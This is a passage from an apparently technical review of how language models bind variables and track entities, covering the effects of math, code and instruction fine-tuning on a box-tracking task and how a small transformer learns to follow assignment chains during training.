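FLoat did worse than Llama-7B on boxes that had not changed and only slightly better on boxes that had, where neither model beat a random baseline. In this version, the description and the answer share the wording "Box 3 contains the", so Llama-7B may have done well on unchanged boxes by continuing the matching phrase. Arithmetic training helps on Prakash and colleagues' version, where reordered words prevent this. Both results are consistent with FLoat having a better positional pointer, but FLoat evidently did not gain a general ability to track changes.

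Other mathematical training did not help consistently either. OpenMathMistral, which was trained on 1.8 million solutions to math problems, usually did worse than its base model. The 34-billion-parameter Llemma, which adds mathematical training to Code Llama, scored 47.86% on changed boxes, compared with 45.46% for Code Llama.

Training on code was more effective. The 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Code Llama consistently beat the Llama 2 models they came from when a box's contents had changed, and DeepSeek-Coder beat DeepSeek. The gains were small for the 7-billion-parameter Code Llama and for CodeGemma. Kim and Schuster had suggested that code gives a stronger training signal because a program works only if its writer keeps track of the values of variables. The amount of data may matter as much as the kind. Code Llama's extra training used 500 billion tokens and DeepSeek-Coder's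 used 2 trillion, while OpenMathMistral's used roughly a hundredth as much data as Code Llama's.

Instruction tuning helped every base model in the comparison but had mixed effects on the code models. The best result on changed boxes, 64.9%, came from a 70-billion-parameter model with both code training and instruction tuning.

These measurements are all of behaviour, so they don't show what code training does to the pointer. CodeLlama-13B would be a good place to look, since Tang and colleagues have already traced its circuits for the box task. Its base model, Llama 2 13B, lacks only the additional training and does worse on the task. Patching activations between the two models could test whether code training strengthens the positional signal, the removal tag or the way the model combines several objects in one answer.

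### How binding develops from scratch

Fine-tuning starts with a model that already has some way of binding. Training a small model from scratch shows how it gets to that point. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a transformer with 37.8 million parameters on 450,000 short programs. Each program has 16 assignments followed by a query for the value of one variable. For example, if the program contains `b = 8`, `q = b` and `z = q`, the value of `z` is 8. The chain of assignments linking the queried variable to its value is one to four steps long, and other assignments act as distractors.

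The model went through three phases:

| Training steps | Accuracy | What the model had learned |
|---|---|---|
| 0–800 | About 12% | The answer is a digit |
| 1,200–14,000 | Up to 56% | The answer is often the number on the first or second line |
| 34,000–105,400 | Over 99% | How to follow the chain of assignments |

In the middle phase, the model got more than half of the programs right without binding anything. It was over 90% accurate when the answer was on the first line and about 65% accurate when it was on the second. Favoring early lines worked because the programs tended to introduce the starting values of long chains early.

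The model kept these shortcuts when it later learned a general mechanism, which it used where they failed. Wu and colleagues changed the number at the start of a chain and patched the resulting activations to see where the number travelled. In most programs, it moved along the chain from one variable to the next and reached the final token through a few heads in the last layer. But when the answer was on the first line of a program with a longer chain, it went straight to the final token in an early layer.

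Later learning builds on earlier mechanisms here, as Prakash and colleagues concluded about fine-tuning. But the experiment doesn't show whether the model uses a positional pointer. As in Davies and colleagues' search, the two prompts in each pair differed only in a value, so patching could not have revealed heads that carry only a variable's place.

Li and Webb trained networks on entity–attribute pairs. The networks developed binding IDs with or without attention, but not reliably with a tiny vocabulary. Limiting each training word to one role, either entity or attribute, had a similar effect. It lowered the flip rate, the share of prompts on which swapping the two IDs makes the network give the other attribute, from 100% to 44%. Whether binding IDs developed therefore depended on the variety of the training data rather than on the architecture.

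In the transformer, two heads in the first layer carried the binding ID at the queried entity, while many heads across several later layers retrieved the attribute. The box circuit similarly has a few Position Transmitters and many Value Fetchers.

Li and Webb's companion task, completing patterns such as ABA and ABB, shows that accuracy is a poor guide to the mechanism. As they restricted more of the words to one role, A or B, accuracy on similar prompts stayed near 100%, but the flip rate for the abstract roles fell from 98% to almost zero. Networks trained on a small vocabulary with the strongest restriction failed when the test reversed the words' roles. With a vocabulary of 100 and no restriction, the flip rate was only 5% when the network first became accurate. Adding more rules raised it to 95%, and much longer training on the original two rules also raised it sharply.

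If the same holds for fine-tuning, narrow data could raise a model's accuracy on boxes by teaching it shortcuts, while varied data would be more likely to strengthen a pointer that works for any object. Goat doesn't fit this idea easily, because it was trained on arithmetic problems with a very limited vocabulary, yet it improved on boxes and objects that those problems never mention. The most likely reason is that Llama-7B had already learned to bind from its much more varied original training, so the arithmetic only had to improve an existing mechanism. Li and Webb say it is unclear how the dynamics they found unfold in large models with mixed data and further training after the main run.

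To test directly whether more varied training data strengthens the pointer, a researcher could fine-tune copies of one base model on box prompts, some with a handful of objects and labels and others with thousands, until all the copies were equally accurate on their training prompts. At each checkpoint, the researcher would patch the Position Transmitters' outputs from each copy into the base model, using objects that none of the copies had seen in fine-tuning. If variety strengthens the pointer, patches from the copies trained on more varied data should help the base model more.
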